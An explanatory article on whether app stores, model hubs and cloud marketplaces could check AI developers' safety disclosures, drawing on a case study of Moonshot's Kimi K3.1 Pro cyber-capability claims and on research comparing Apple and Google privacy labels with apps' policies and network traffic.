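# Can app stores, model hubs and cloud marketplaces verify AI safety disclosures? The evidence from app privacy labels

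## What a gatekeeper would have to check

A distribution gatekeeper is a company that decides whether a product reaches users through its channel. Many people and firms get artificial intelligence (AI) systems through gatekeepers such as app stores, model hubs and cloud marketplaces. Developers publish a good deal about the safety of their systems, mostly without anyone else checking it. A common proposal is to have gatekeepers check this information, since they already control what they list. How much they could check depends on what the developer gives them.

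Developers upload their finished apps to a store such as Apple's App Store, and Apple can read and run the code before offering an app to the public. But an AI app often sends the user's words to a model on a separate server, and the store never receives that model.

A model hub receives the model itself. On Hugging Face, the best-known hub, developers upload model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes such sites, including the code host GitHub and the image-model site Civitai, as a new form of platform for user-generated content.

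A cloud marketplace may receive the least. A company that lists an AI service on Amazon's AWS Marketplace can keep the model on its own computers and sell access through an endpoint, an address to which customers send their requests. Amazon can then send requests and read the answers, as any customer can, but it holds neither the code nor the weights. (In other listings the weights sit on the cloud company's machines, which puts that company nearer to the position of a model hub.)

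Gatekeepers sometimes turn products away. In 2022 the machine learning researcher Yannic Kilcher uploaded to Hugging Face a language model called GPT-4chan, which he had tuned on more than 130 million posts from a far-right-leaning board of the website 4chan. He had also used it to post more than 30,000 times on 4chan. According to Gorwa and Veale, Hugging Face had no content policy that fitted the case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added disclaimers and switched off the features that let visitors try or deploy it with a click. The staff later blocked access completely. The argument was mainly over what the model did and how Kilcher had used it, and much less over whether he had described it truthfully. Checking a disclosure is a narrower job than that kind of moderation, because whether a description is true doesn't depend on whether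 the model is dangerous.

### Safety disclosures and privacy labels

A safety disclosure is a developer's published statement about an AI system's behaviour, tests, training, limits or safeguards. A developer might write that a chatbot refuses to help with weapons, that it gave harmful answers to 4% of the prompts in a test, that its training data left out medical records, that nobody should rely on it for a diagnosis, or that a filter screens its output. Such statements appear in launch posts, in technical reports and in the model cards that accompany models on a hub. Most are self-reports that nobody checked for accuracy before publication.

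The closest precedent is the privacy label, which Apple has required of app developers since December 2020 and Google since 2022. The developer fills in a short standard form about what data the app collects and what happens to it. The store shows the answers on the app's page, where people decide whether to install it, and can refuse to list the app. A safety label for AI systems would have the same design, so the comparison is fair. Researchers have spent years checking privacy labels against privacy policies, app code and network traffic, and they have found many discrepancies.

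That research relies mainly on two methods. Static analysis means reading an app's code without running it, usually with software that searches for instructions that collect or send data. It covers parts of the app that a tester might never open, but it can flag code that never runs. Dynamic analysis means running the app and recording what it sends and to whom. It detects actual transmissions, but only those that the tester's actions trigger.

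Both methods suit privacy because a data flow is an observable event. If a developer declares that an app does not collect location, one recording of the app sending the phone's coordinates to an advertising company is enough to refute the declaration. Safety depends on how a model tends to behave, and a harmful tendency may show only under some inputs. A weak tendency takes far more work to find than a strong one like GPT-4chan's, which anyone could notice. A graduate student whom Gorwa and Veale quote gave the model's demo four harmless tweets, and got a racial slur on the first try and a conspiracy theory about Jews on the third.

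Suppose a developer discloses that a chatbot never gives instructions for making a certain poison. A tester sends it *n* prompts and sees no such answer. If the true rate of bad answers is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after a thousand prompts with no bad answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3,000 bad answers per million prompts. The calculation also assumes that the tester's prompts resemble those of real users, but someone who wants the poison will search for wording that works.

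Dynamic analysis of apps has a milder form of this weakness, because an app has a limited number of screens and buttons and static analysis can cover some of what the tester missed. A language model accepts any text, and nobody can read its weights the way an engineer reads code.

Hubs have an extra difficulty because users can alter a model after downloading it. Gorwa and Veale point out that people can build harmful systems from freely available general-purpose models. A disclosure about safeguards that is true of the copy on the hub may therefore be false of altered copies.

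### Three kinds of check, and a claim that escapes them

A *document check* confirms that a required form, mark or file is present and complete. For a privacy label, it confirms that the developer has answered every question. Software can do this for millions of listings, but the check doesn't assess whether the answers are true.

An *artefact check*, such as static analysis, compares a disclosure with the files that the developer submitted, such as app code or model weights. A *behavioural test* compares a disclosure with what the running system does. Examples include dynamic analysis of an app and sending a chatbot a thousand prompts. A cloud marketplace that has only an endpoint can run behavioural tests but not artefact checks, because it has no files to inspect.

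A *process claim* is a statement about what the developer did, such as filtering the training data or having experts attack the model before release. A gatekeeper cannot fully confirm such a claim by inspecting the files or testing the system's behaviour. Privacy labels also contain claims that are hard to check. For example, a gatekeeper cannot verify what a developer says it does with data on its servers by monitoring the phone.

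### The example of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a large language model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with an unusually specific safety disclosure. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, and it said that it had removed cyberattack-related material from the training to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A separate version, which Moonshot trained with that material left in and did not release, solved 90.5%.

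| Model | Score on Moonshot's test | Public weights? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 81.0% | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival | 85.7% | Yes |
| K3.1 Pro version without the cuts | 90.5% | No |

All four scores come from Moonshot. If they are accurate, the filtering produced a real but small reduction. The new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3 without filtering and scored 47.7 points higher with it, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. Maier (2026) credits Moonshot with publishing a rare comparison of results with and without filtering, and also notes that 81% is high for a model anyone can download, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter article on the launch.

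Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the model's weights by November 4, and they were on Hugging Face by November 5, when TechNode published *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). What could Hugging Face have checked at that point?

The model's page on the hub, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has a model card, a named licence, the weight files and a tag for evaluation results. A script could run a document check in a second to confirm that these are present, but the model would pass even if Moonshot had invented the 81%.

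For an artefact check, Hugging Face could count the model's parameters (2.8 trillion, according to the page) and read the custom code that comes with the weights. That code matters for security because it runs on the user's computer when they load the model. But neither check would help verify what Moonshot disclosed about hacking, because no known method can determine from a model's weights how often it succeeds at exploiting software. Privacy labels are much easier to check this way, since reading the submitted files is often enough to catch a false label.

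That leaves the behavioural test, and Maier describes the one that Moonshot used. The model receives a short hint and both the source code and the compiled version of a program with a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The targets include the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) and Node.js (which runs JavaScript on servers). Their protections against such attacks stay switched on.

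Anyone with the weights and enough hardware for a model of this size can run this kind of test, but reproducing Moonshot's own figure is harder. The benchmark is internal, so an outsider needs Moonshot's tasks or a substitute, which will give a different number. The same model should also score lower if the tester allows only one attempt per task. A tester with the original tasks and settings could confirm the 81% but not the 90.5%, which comes from weights that Moonshot did not release. The size of the drop, which is the evidence for the filtering's effect, therefore remains self-reported.

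Outside bodies have nonetheless tested Moonshot's models on tasks they chose themselves. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined K3 before its weights came out in July, in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% on a benchmark called ExploitBench, against 24% for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. On 41 tasks involving V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20. Moonshot reported a similar score for K3, 33.3%, on its own test, but the benchmarks differ, so the match confirms little. Because of how K3 was hosted, the two bodies ran only some of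 their tests, which made their overall estimate of its ability less certain. A cloud marketplace that holds only an endpoint could meet the same obstacle.

In December AISI published tests of the newer model, K3.1 Pro, on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that the American company Anthropic released in June, though neither model completed the hardest range. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach that level.

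Whether this result counts against Moonshot depends on exactly what the company disclosed. Constantin says the cuts were meant to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's finding. But Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, a Reuters report, quotes the company as aiming not to extend the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability. Closed models set that frontier, and matching one released four months earlier does not extend it, so under this wording the same result looks like support for the disclosure. A gatekeeper would have to settle the wording with the developer before running any tests.

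The process claim is that Moonshot removed security-related data from the model's training. By Maier's account, it did so at two stages: mid-training, in which the model learns from a large body of general material, and reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A test score cannot establish whether this happened. A model that is very good at ordinary programming may be able to exploit flaws without being trained to, so a high score would not refute the claim. Moonshot could also have produced a low score without removing the data, by training the model to refuse such tasks or by training it less.

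A tester could more directly try to make K3.1 Pro recite a known guide to writing exploits, since generative models tend to memorise some of their training material, as Gorwa and Veale note. If it did, the guide had almost certainly been in the training data at some point. But Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so the guide could have entered during K3's earlier training, before the cuts. A failure to recite it would show even less, since models can't recite most of their training material.

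Confirming the removal would require the data from before and after the filtering, and training records that link the filtered data to the published weights. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot released K3's weights and an account of how it had collected the data, but not the datasets. Maier found no information about training data in the launch post for K3.1 Pro beyond the account of the cuts. To vouch for the filtering, a hub would have to get the data and records from Moonshot and check that they were complete.

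## Apple's privacy labels

Since December 2020, Apple has required a privacy label for every new app and every update to an existing one. The label appears some way down the app's App Store page.

Xiao, Li and colleagues, in *Lalaine*, a study from the USENIX Security conference of 2023, describe the form's four layers:

| Layer | Number of options | Options or examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usage | 4 | Used for tracking, linked to the user, collected but not linked to the user, not collected at all |
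| Purpose | 6 | Third-party advertising, the developer's own advertising or marketing, analytics, product personalisation, app functionality, other |
| Data type | 14 | Contact Info, Location, Identifiers |
| Data item | 32 | Email Address, Precise Location, Device ID |

Tracking here means following a person across other companies' apps and websites, such as by sharing data with advertising networks or data brokers. Data is "linked" if the developer ties it to the user's identity. A weather app's developer might declare that the app collects Precise Location for app functionality without linking it to the user. Developers can combine the first three usage categories, but they cannot combine Data Not Collected with any other. If they choose it, a blue tick appears on the app's page.

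Apple counts data as collected only if it leaves the phone in a way that lets the developer or its partners access it for an extended period. The developer must disclose the data collected by the whole app, including by any code from other companies.

Apple states that it has not verified developers' answers, as Xiao and colleagues noted in a 2022 preprint of their study. It checks only that the form has been filled in, and a developer who leaves it blank cannot publish a new app or an update.

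### Getting developers to fill in the form

Even the document check took years to cover most of the store. For *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022), Balash, Ali and colleagues recorded the labels of about 1.6 million apps almost every week from July 2021 to October 2022. The share of apps with a label rose from 42.1% to 70.1%, mainly because new apps came with one. Among apps released before the rule, only about 53% had a label by the end, because the rule applies to an older app only when its developer updates it.

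Some developers had to add a label to an existing app before they could release an update, and 50% of them chose Data Not Collected. Among those who added a label voluntarily, about 42% did. Balash and colleagues suspect that many in the first group just wanted to finish the form quickly. This is plausible because Data Not Collected leaves nothing else to fill in. But the two groups may also have had different kinds of apps, and the study did not examine what the apps did.

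Developers rarely changed a label after posting it. Of more than a million labelled apps, 18,698 changed their usage categories during the study. The moving company U-Haul labelled its app Data Not Collected until May 2022, although screenshots on the app's App Store page showed user accounts with addresses, payment details and past orders. Its next label listed usage data, diagnostics and location, but still left out the addresses, payments and orders.

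First Command Bank's label was wrong in the opposite direction. In October 2021 the bank replaced a detailed label with Data Not Collected, for an app that customers use to deposit cheques and pay bills. Balash and colleagues conclude that the bank did this knowingly, though a careless click would have produced the same label. A reviewer who compared the labels with the screenshots could have caught both errors without opening either app.

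### Comparing labels with privacy policies

Apple also requires developers to provide a privacy policy, the longer legal text about what they do with data. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (Ali, Balash and colleagues, 2024) used software to compare privacy policies with the labels for 474,669 apps. The researchers trained a language model on policies that law students had annotated. The model classified each passage of an app's policy, and the researchers translated the results into label entries. For example, a passage about collecting identifiable data became "Data Linked to You".

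Developers declared linked data on the labels of 190,965 apps. The policies of another 228,539 apps described linked data that the labels left out. Of the 172,924 apps labelled Data Not Collected, only 4,359 had a policy with a matching statement, and the researchers report that 97% had a policy indicating that the app did collect data.

Ali and colleagues stress that neither the label nor the policy is a reliable record of what an app does, so the 97% should not be read as the share of false labels. About 65% of the apps had policies that resembled one of 15 common templates, and a small developer who pastes in a template may declare data collection that the app never performs. The model also makes mistakes, and the policies it was trained on predate current privacy laws. When the researchers recorded the traffic of 30 apps, they found data practices that differed from both the labels and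 the policies.

They propose the comparison as a first check that warns developers of a possible error. It seems well suited to that, because it is practical to run on every submission and a false alarm does little harm to an honest developer. It would be a weak basis for rejecting an app.

### Comparing labels with what apps send

Xiao and colleagues went further and ran the apps. Their system, also called Lalaine, searches an app's code (an artefact check) and records the app as it runs (a behavioural test).

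They first downloaded 366,685 apps from the US store between October 2021 and April 2022. Running all of them would have taken too long, so they used two filters to find likely problem cases. The first searched each app's code for the names of iOS functions that return data such as the phone's location or device ID. It took 20 hours to search the whole collection and flagged 161,262 apps. The second compared labels with privacy policies, much as Ali and colleagues did, and flagged 53,376. Together, the two filters flagged 194,320 different apps, including 20,318 that both caught.

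The researchers sampled 6,332 of these apps to run. Each app ran for three minutes on a jailbroken iPhone (one without Apple's usual restrictions) while software tapped through its screens. Lalaine recorded which functions the app called, what they returned and what the app sent over the internet. About a fifth of the apps would not run properly under these conditions, which left 5,102 fully tested.

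Lalaine then compared the values returned by functions with the app's outgoing traffic. If a function returned the phone's advertising identifier, a long string of letters and digits, and the same string appeared in the traffic, Lalaine recorded that the app had sent a Device ID. For data that does not come from such functions, it searched for field names such as "blood_type". A classifier then inferred the purpose from clues such as who received the data, which piece of code had requested it and how often. The result was a list pairing each data item with a purpose, to compare with the label.

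For any one data item, let *L* be the set of purposes on the label and *A* the set of purposes found in the traffic. Xiao and colleagues define three kinds of discrepancy:

- *Neglected disclosure*: the label has no entry for the item at all. The developer of CloudMall, a coupon and price-comparison app, declared only diagnostics, but the app sent email addresses to Google Analytics.
- *Contrary disclosure*: *A* contains a purpose that is missing from *L*, and *L* contains a purpose that is missing from *A*. An example is a developer who declares Device ID for app functionality only, when the app uses it for advertising only. In 347 cases developers had declared app functionality for data that served advertising.
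- *Inadequate disclosure*: every purpose in *L* is also in *A*, but *A* contains more. An example is a developer who declares Device ID for analytics when the app uses it for analytics and advertising.

Of the 5,102 apps, 3,423 (67%) had at least one discrepancy. Lalaine found neglected disclosure in 3,281 apps, contrary disclosure in 1,628 and inadequate disclosure in 677. Many apps were in more than one group.

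The split between contrary and inadequate labels is the least certain result. If an app uses a data item for the declared purpose, but not during the three minutes of testing, a label that is only incomplete will count as contrary. The actual purposes are also inferred, although a manual check of 1,000 of them found 94.3% correct.

To test the whole system, the researchers checked 81 apps by hand and found faulty labels on 64. Lalaine caught about three quarters of those 64, and 94% of the apps it flagged did have a faulty label. Not every fault is serious. Developers most often left out diagnostic data, such as screen size and system version. They also commonly left out user IDs, device IDs and location, which matter more.

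The 67% is not a rate for the App Store, because the researchers chose the apps for looking suspicious. They also ran 400 apps that neither filter had flagged, and these did much better. The shares of apps with faulty labels were:

| | Label and policy disagree | Label and policy agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code search flagged the app | 66% | 72% |
| Code search did not flag it | 69% | 10% |

(The three suspected groups average slightly more than 67% here, a small inconsistency in the paper.) Applying 67% to the 194,320 suspected apps and 9.75%, the unrounded figure, to the other 172,365 gives about 40% for the whole collection. This estimate is rough because the researchers found their apps through a list of Android app names rather than by sampling Apple's store at random, and the apps they could not test may differ from the rest. The true share could well be higher, since Lalaine misses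 about a quarter of the faulty apps.

The table also shows that a store could catch some problems, but not all, by comparing an app's label with its privacy policy. Disagreement between the two was a strong warning for apps whose code looked harmless. But agreement was no reassurance for apps that called the listed functions, because their developers had often left the same data out of both.

### Where the errors come from

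Developers can publish false labels without meaning to, mainly because of third-party software development kits (SDKs), which they build into their apps to show advertisements, count users or send notifications. In games, 97% of the data missing from labels went to third parties.

A careful developer would ask the SDK's maker what to declare. Of the 30 most popular SDKs in the sample, 18 came with a guide to filling in the label. Xiao and colleagues built sample apps with these SDKs, observed what data they collected, and judged 11 of the 18 guides faulty: seven were incorrect, three were incomplete and one was vague. (The 2022 preprint had put the total at 14.)

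The analytics SDK Flurry collected precise location by default, and the researchers found it doing so in 76 apps with faulty labels. Flurry's guide for developers did not list location as data to declare. According to the guide for another SDK, Branch, the SDK collected no location data, but it always sent the phone's IP address, which counts as location data under Apple's definitions. Facebook's guide was vague, with "may" before every kind of collection. Of 908 apps with Facebook's SDK, 694 had labels that left out what it collected.

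In these cases a developer who followed the instructions would still have published a false label. A developer who builds a chatbot on another company's model depends on that company's documentation in much the same way.

Apple could correct many labels at once by checking the popular SDKs, which are far fewer than apps. However, it could fill in a label entry from the SDK alone only if the SDK always collects that data item. Some SDKs collect a data item by default but let the developer switch this off, and others collect it only if the developer switches it on.

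Some errors have causes other than a bad guide. The notification service OneSignal receives extra user data only when a developer writes a line of code to send it. An app for members of a trade union sent OneSignal social security numbers and employee IDs this way, but its label disclosed neither. Other app owners wrote no code because they used a service that builds apps automatically. All 15 faulty apps from one such service, Appy Pie, carried the label Data Not Collected, although at least one sent the user's precise location to Appy Pie's servers.

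Apple's definitions also cause problems. Apple gives each phone an identifier shared by all of a company's apps, and some developers may not have realised that it counts as a Device ID. In 140 apps, the developer declared coarse location but the app collected precise location. Differing definitions may also help explain why Khandelwal and colleagues, cited in *PrivPRISM* (2026), found that the labels did not match for 60% of more than 100,000 apps listed in both Apple's and Google's stores.

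Apple's rules also have a loophole, because developers don't have to declare data that websites collect while the user browses the open web. Xiao and colleagues found 169 apps that passed personal data along by opening the phone's browser. A Brazilian banking app, for example, put the user's exact coordinates in the web address it opened, and the page then sent them to advertising and analytics companies. It is arguable whether this breaks Apple's rules, but either way the label is of little use to the bank's customers.

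### What happens on the server

Xiao and colleagues did not test the top layer of the label, which users see first. Whether a company links data to a person's identity usually depends on what it does on its own servers, after the data has left the phone. The researchers give the example of two Apple apps, Contacts and Apple News, which both collect a device identifier. According to their labels, Apple links the identifier to the user's identity in News but not in Contacts, a difference that is hard to detect from the phone.

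For 228,539 apps, the privacy policy described linked data but the label did not. These discrepancies are especially hard to resolve. At least one of the two documents is wrong or loosely worded, but to find out which, somebody would have to examine the developer's databases or trust the developer's account of them.

The same problem affects the word "collect". Under Apple's definition, a weather app that sends a location to a server has not collected it if the server returns a forecast and discards the location at once. The app's recorded traffic would look the same if the server kept the location for years. Lalaine treats data as collected if it leaves the phone, so some of the labels it flagged as faulty may be correct. It is hard to say how many, but advertising companies are unlikely to have discarded much of the data they received at once.

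Apple's App Privacy Report, introduced in 2021, already gives users a record of what apps do on their phones. It lists how often each app has accessed the user's location, camera, contacts and so on over the past seven days, and which internet domains the app has contacted. The report is based on observation rather than developers' claims, but it is off by default, and users have to compare it with the privacy label themselves.

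Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Big Step Forward?*, discussed Apple's App Privacy Report with 12 iPhone users at a Chinese university and concluded that it was of limited practical help. The users wanted to know why an app had accessed their data and who was behind the domain names. A list of domains can't show why the app accessed the data or what the recipient did with it.

### A declaration that software can read

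Since May 2024, Apple has also required developers to submit a *privacy manifest* with their apps. This is a file inside the app that declares, in a fixed format, whether the app tracks users, which domains it contacts to do so, what data it collects and why it uses certain system functions. The manifest is mainly for Apple's reviewers and their software, while the label is for users. In principle, the manifest should make disclosures easier to check, because a program can compare the listed domains with recorded traffic without using a language model to interpret them.

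*AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Apple's privacy labels work on the Apple Vision Pro, a headset introduced in 2024. Apple provides no way for outsiders to control the headset with software, so the researchers mounted one on a dummy head, used a small circuit board to imitate a Bluetooth mouse and keyboard, and pressed the physical buttons with motors. Their system explored each app for up to 20 minutes while a laptop recorded the traffic. In an earlier trial on 50 other apps, the system found 151 of the 157 violations that people found by hand.

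Only 84 of the 324 apps in the main study contained a manifest. Some of the others may lack one because they were last submitted before May 2024. All 84 developers had given their reasons for using system functions, but only 30 had listed any data that the app collected. Xiong and colleagues suspect that most developers treat the manifest as a formality. The researchers found violations in 41 of the 84 manifests. In 23 of those 41, the developer had declared that the app did not track users, but the app sent personal data to known tracking domains.

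The manifest should make those 23 contradictions easy to catch, since a program only has to compare a yes-or-no answer with a list of domains. But some are debatable, because the domains include not only doubleclick.net, which belongs to Google's advertising business, but also those of Mixpanel and Amplitude, which sell analytics. An analytics company that only counts an app's users for its developer is not obviously tracking anyone in Apple's sense. Whether it does anything else with the data depends, again, on what happens on its servers.

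The study covered only free apps on a young platform with few users, so its percentages may not carry over to the iPhone. Across policies, labels and manifests, 188 of the 324 apps (58%) had at least one violation, and third-party SDKs accounted for most of the undisclosed traffic. The manifest changed the format of the declaration, but the developer still writes it and may not know what the SDKs do.

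Xiong and colleagues recommend that Apple compare manifests with recorded traffic when it reviews an app. The equipment need not be expensive. Lalaine tested about 600 apps a day on four iPhones. At that rate, 400 phones would take 20 days to test the 1.2 million apps that Ali and colleagues counted in the store in January 2024.

Handling the results would take more work. Apple reproduced the findings that Xiong and colleagues reported to it, but only 10 of the 119 developers the researchers wrote to replied. Two agreed to correct or refine their disclosures, four said they had relied on what the SDK's maker told them, and four disputed the findings or how the researchers had classified the data. One of these last four argued that a token for measuring the results of advertisements was not a Device ID. If Apple ran such tests across the store, its staff would have to settle many similar disputes.

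## Google Play's Data safety section

Google followed Apple in 2022 with its own privacy labels. Since July 20 of that year, every developer on Google Play, the main store for Android apps, has had to fill in a form about how each app handles user data, even if the app collects none. Google shows the answers on the app's page under the heading "Data safety".

Many developers missed the deadline. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) examined about 1.1 million apps with at least 1,000 downloads and found that only 46.8% had a label in May 2023, ten months after the deadline. Every app with more than 10 billion downloads had one, compared with 39% of apps in the least-downloaded group.

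### The form and its exemptions

The label has three parts. *Data collected* covers what the app sends off the phone, *Data shared* covers what goes to third parties, and *Security practices* covers practices such as encryption and whether users can have their data deleted. For collection and sharing, the developer chooses from 38 data types in 14 categories and states why the data is collected or shared. Apple's form does not separate sharing from collection, but it covers tracking and identity, which Google's does not.

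Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues (2024), in *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, a study from the USENIX Security conference, set out what Google lets developers leave off the label:

- *From collection*: data that the app processes only on the phone, data with end-to-end encryption (which only the sender and the recipient can read), and data that a server processes "ephemerally", meaning briefly and without storing it.
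- *From sharing*: data sent to a "service provider" that processes it on the developer's behalf, transfers required by law, anonymous data, and transfers that the user starts or agrees to after a prominent notice in the app.

Outsiders can hardly check whether the service-provider exemption applies, because the traffic looks identical either way. A weather app, for example, might send the phone's location to an analytics company. If the company uses the location only to produce reports for the developer, it is a service provider, and the developer can truthfully declare that the app shares nothing. If the company combines it with data from other developers' apps to build advertising profiles, Google counts the same transmission as sharing.

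Researchers disagree about what the form means. Khatun, Noureddine and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, found that 24% of 3,111 apps without a privacy policy were labeled as sharing data but collecting none. They call this logically inconsistent, since data has to leave the phone before anyone can share it. Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Privacy Labels of Applications in Android and iOS*, found the same pattern but consider it legitimate, because an SDK can send data straight to its maker without the developer ever receiving it. Both teams cite Google's documentation. Google nonetheless says the developer alone is responsible for a complete and accurate label.

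### Running almost 5,000 apps

Arkalakis and colleagues compared apps' labels with what the apps do. They collected 4,986 free apps, up to 250 of the most popular in each of 20 categories. They tested an early version of their system on these apps in September 2022, then ran the main tests in March, June and September 2023 on those still in the store.

Each app ran for five minutes on a Google Pixel phone while software tapped through its screens. The researchers granted every permission in advance. If an app asked for consent to data collection, the software ran it twice, accepting once and refusing once.

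To detect collection, the system monitored 6,955 Android functions, of which the apps called 295. Two researchers separately decided which label entries, if any, each of the 295 required. They agreed completely on 242 and settled the rest by discussion, concluding that 94 functions required an entry. For example, an app that calls the function for the phone's last known location should have Location on its label. If the entry was missing, the researchers recorded a discrepancy.

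To detect sharing, they routed the phone's traffic through a computer that could read it and searched for values they knew, such as the phone's advertising identifier and an invented user's name and email address. They also searched for common encodings and scrambled forms of these values.

| Test | Apps | Any discrepancy | Undeclared collection | Undeclared sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
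| March 2023 | 4,157 | 80.9% | 69.1% | 43.2% |
| June 2023 | 4,157 | 80.7% | 69.2% | 42.1% |
| September 2023 | just over 3,900 | 81.5% | 69.4% | 44.1% |

Most of the faulty labels were incomplete rather than empty. On average, the developers of apps with discrepancies had declared about 64% of what the researchers thought they should. For about 13% of all the apps, the developers declared nothing, although the apps accessed or sent data that needed an entry. Location made little difference. The researchers also tested the versions of 100 apps offered in ten countries, and the results for Germany, which has a strict privacy law, were about the same as for the United States.

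The system could also trace each function call to the code that made it. Third-party libraries (SDKs and similar ready-made code) accounted for 59% of the undeclared collection and the apps' own code for 41%. The 41% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers counted any library missing from their list as the app's own code.

Still, better SDK guidance would solve less of the problem than the 59% suggests. Only 27% of the apps with undeclared collection had discrepancies from libraries alone, and most had them from both sources. The most common library was Google's own android.gms, the source of discrepancies in 1,163 apps, followed by Facebook's, with 828.

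### How far to trust the 81%

Arkalakis and colleagues count any undeclared access or transmission as a discrepancy, partly because they think Google's exemptions are too generous. The figure is therefore not the share of labels that break Google's rules.

The bigger problem is with the collection figures. Google counts data as collected only if it leaves the phone, but the researchers recorded a discrepancy as soon as an app called the relevant function. For instance, many apps called a function that reports whether the phone is overheating. A game might use this to reduce its graphics quality and never send the reading anywhere, but the researchers would still expect an entry for "App info and performance" in the app's label.

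In September 2023, 1,087 apps that showed no consent dialogue lacked that entry even though the researchers thought they needed it. Precise location, which matters much more to users, was missing from 237.

The sharing figures are based on data that left the phone, but the researchers could not tell which recipients were service providers. They also seem to count data that an app sends to its own developer as sharing. For example, they fault Skype for declaring that it collected certain data but not that it sent the data over the network. Under Google's definitions, sending data to the developer's own servers is collection, which Skype had declared. The researchers also list Microsoft's Word and Excel as leaking names and email addresses, but they don't say who received them. If Microsoft did, that was not sharing under Google's definitions.

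The consent exemption, however, explains very little. It can't apply to apps that never ask for consent, and 80% of those apps had a discrepancy in September.

Other limits of the method make the figures too low. The search could not recognise values that an app had encrypted before sending them. Five minutes is not long enough to reach every screen, and the software could log in only to apps that accept a Google account. It also could not detect the collection of data such as religious beliefs, which no Android function returns.

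The published numbers are not enough to calculate the true rate of false labels. The 44% of apps with undeclared sharing is a better starting point than the 81%, because each of those apps transmitted data. Accounting for Google's exemptions would lower the 44%, and accounting for encrypted traffic would raise it.

### Google's own apps and apps with a security review

In July 2023 Arkalakis and colleagues also tested Google's own apps by hand. Of 151 apps, 99 ran on their phones, and 47 of those had discrepancies. Google's phone-calling app, for example, requested the user's location without declaring it. None of the discrepancies came from third-party code.

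A failure rate of nearly half could mean that even Google, which wrote the form, can't fill it in correctly. But it also suggests that the researchers used stricter definitions than Google, which presumably knows its own. In 24 of the apps, the undeclared sharing involved device identifiers and similar data. Google's rules would not require the apps to declare these as shared if they went to Google. The phone app's location request may also be harmless if the location never left the phone.

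Some labels also state that the app has passed an independent security review. The developer pays an outside organisation to test the app against a published mobile security standard. Google warns that the review may not cover the label's accuracy, although the standard's testing guide describes how to check whether an app discloses its use of private data.

Few apps in the sample had this badge. Of the reviewed apps, 16 of 34 had discrepancies in March, 8 of 26 in June and 9 of 27 in September. These rates, between 31% and 47%, are well below the 81% for the whole sample, perhaps only because developers who pay for a review are more careful to begin with.

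### Comparing labels with policies

For its 2023 report *See No Evil*, the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, manually compared the labels of 40 popular Android apps with their privacy policies. According to *PrivPRISM*, nearly 40% of the apps had significant discrepancies. Google objected that Mozilla had compared company-wide policies with labels for individual apps.

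Arkalakis and colleagues included Mozilla's 20 free apps in their tests and found no discrepancies in ten that Mozilla had graded "Poor" or "Needs Improvement" a month earlier. Some developers may have corrected their labels in the meantime. But, as Google argued, a privacy policy can also describe far more than the app does.

*PrivPRISM* used language models to extract data types from privacy policies, then compared them with the apps' labels. It found discrepancies in 53% of 3,400 game policies and 61% of 1,254 policies for other apps. Many developers use one policy for several apps, so the study compared each policy only with the label of its most downloaded app. The paper nevertheless presents the percentages as shares of 7,770 popular games and 1,711 other apps.

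For each pair, let *P* be the set of data types in the policy and *L* the set on the label. The researchers calculated two shares:

- |*P* ∩ *L*| / |*L*|, the share of the label's entries that also appear in the policy. For data collection by games, this averaged 82%.
- |*P* ∩ *L*| / |*P*|, the share of the policy's data types that also appear on the label. This averaged only 24%.

So the policies usually covered what was on the labels, but the labels left out most of what was in the policies. The exact numbers may be unreliable. The paper also reports that 46.7% of the game pairs scored 100% on both measures, so neither average over all the pairs could be below 46.7%. Either the averages leave out some pairs or one of the figures is wrong.

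To test the effect of shared policies, the researchers merged the labels of all the games under each policy and compared the merged labels with the policy. The share of the policy's data types found on the labels rose by 9 percentage points for collection and 7 for sharing. Google's objection therefore explains part of the gap, though a policy may also cover a website or other products that have no label.

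Khatun and colleagues compared the labels and privacy policies of 6,051 apps, collected in August and September 2025. For each of Google's 14 data categories, they recorded whether the policy and the label mentioned it. The two differed in 33% of cases for data collection and 31% for data sharing, mostly because the policy mentioned a category that the label did not.

Agreement in two thirds of cases sounds better than it is, because most apps have no reason to mention most categories, and two documents that are both silent count as agreeing. Khatun and colleagues correct for this with Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement:

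κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

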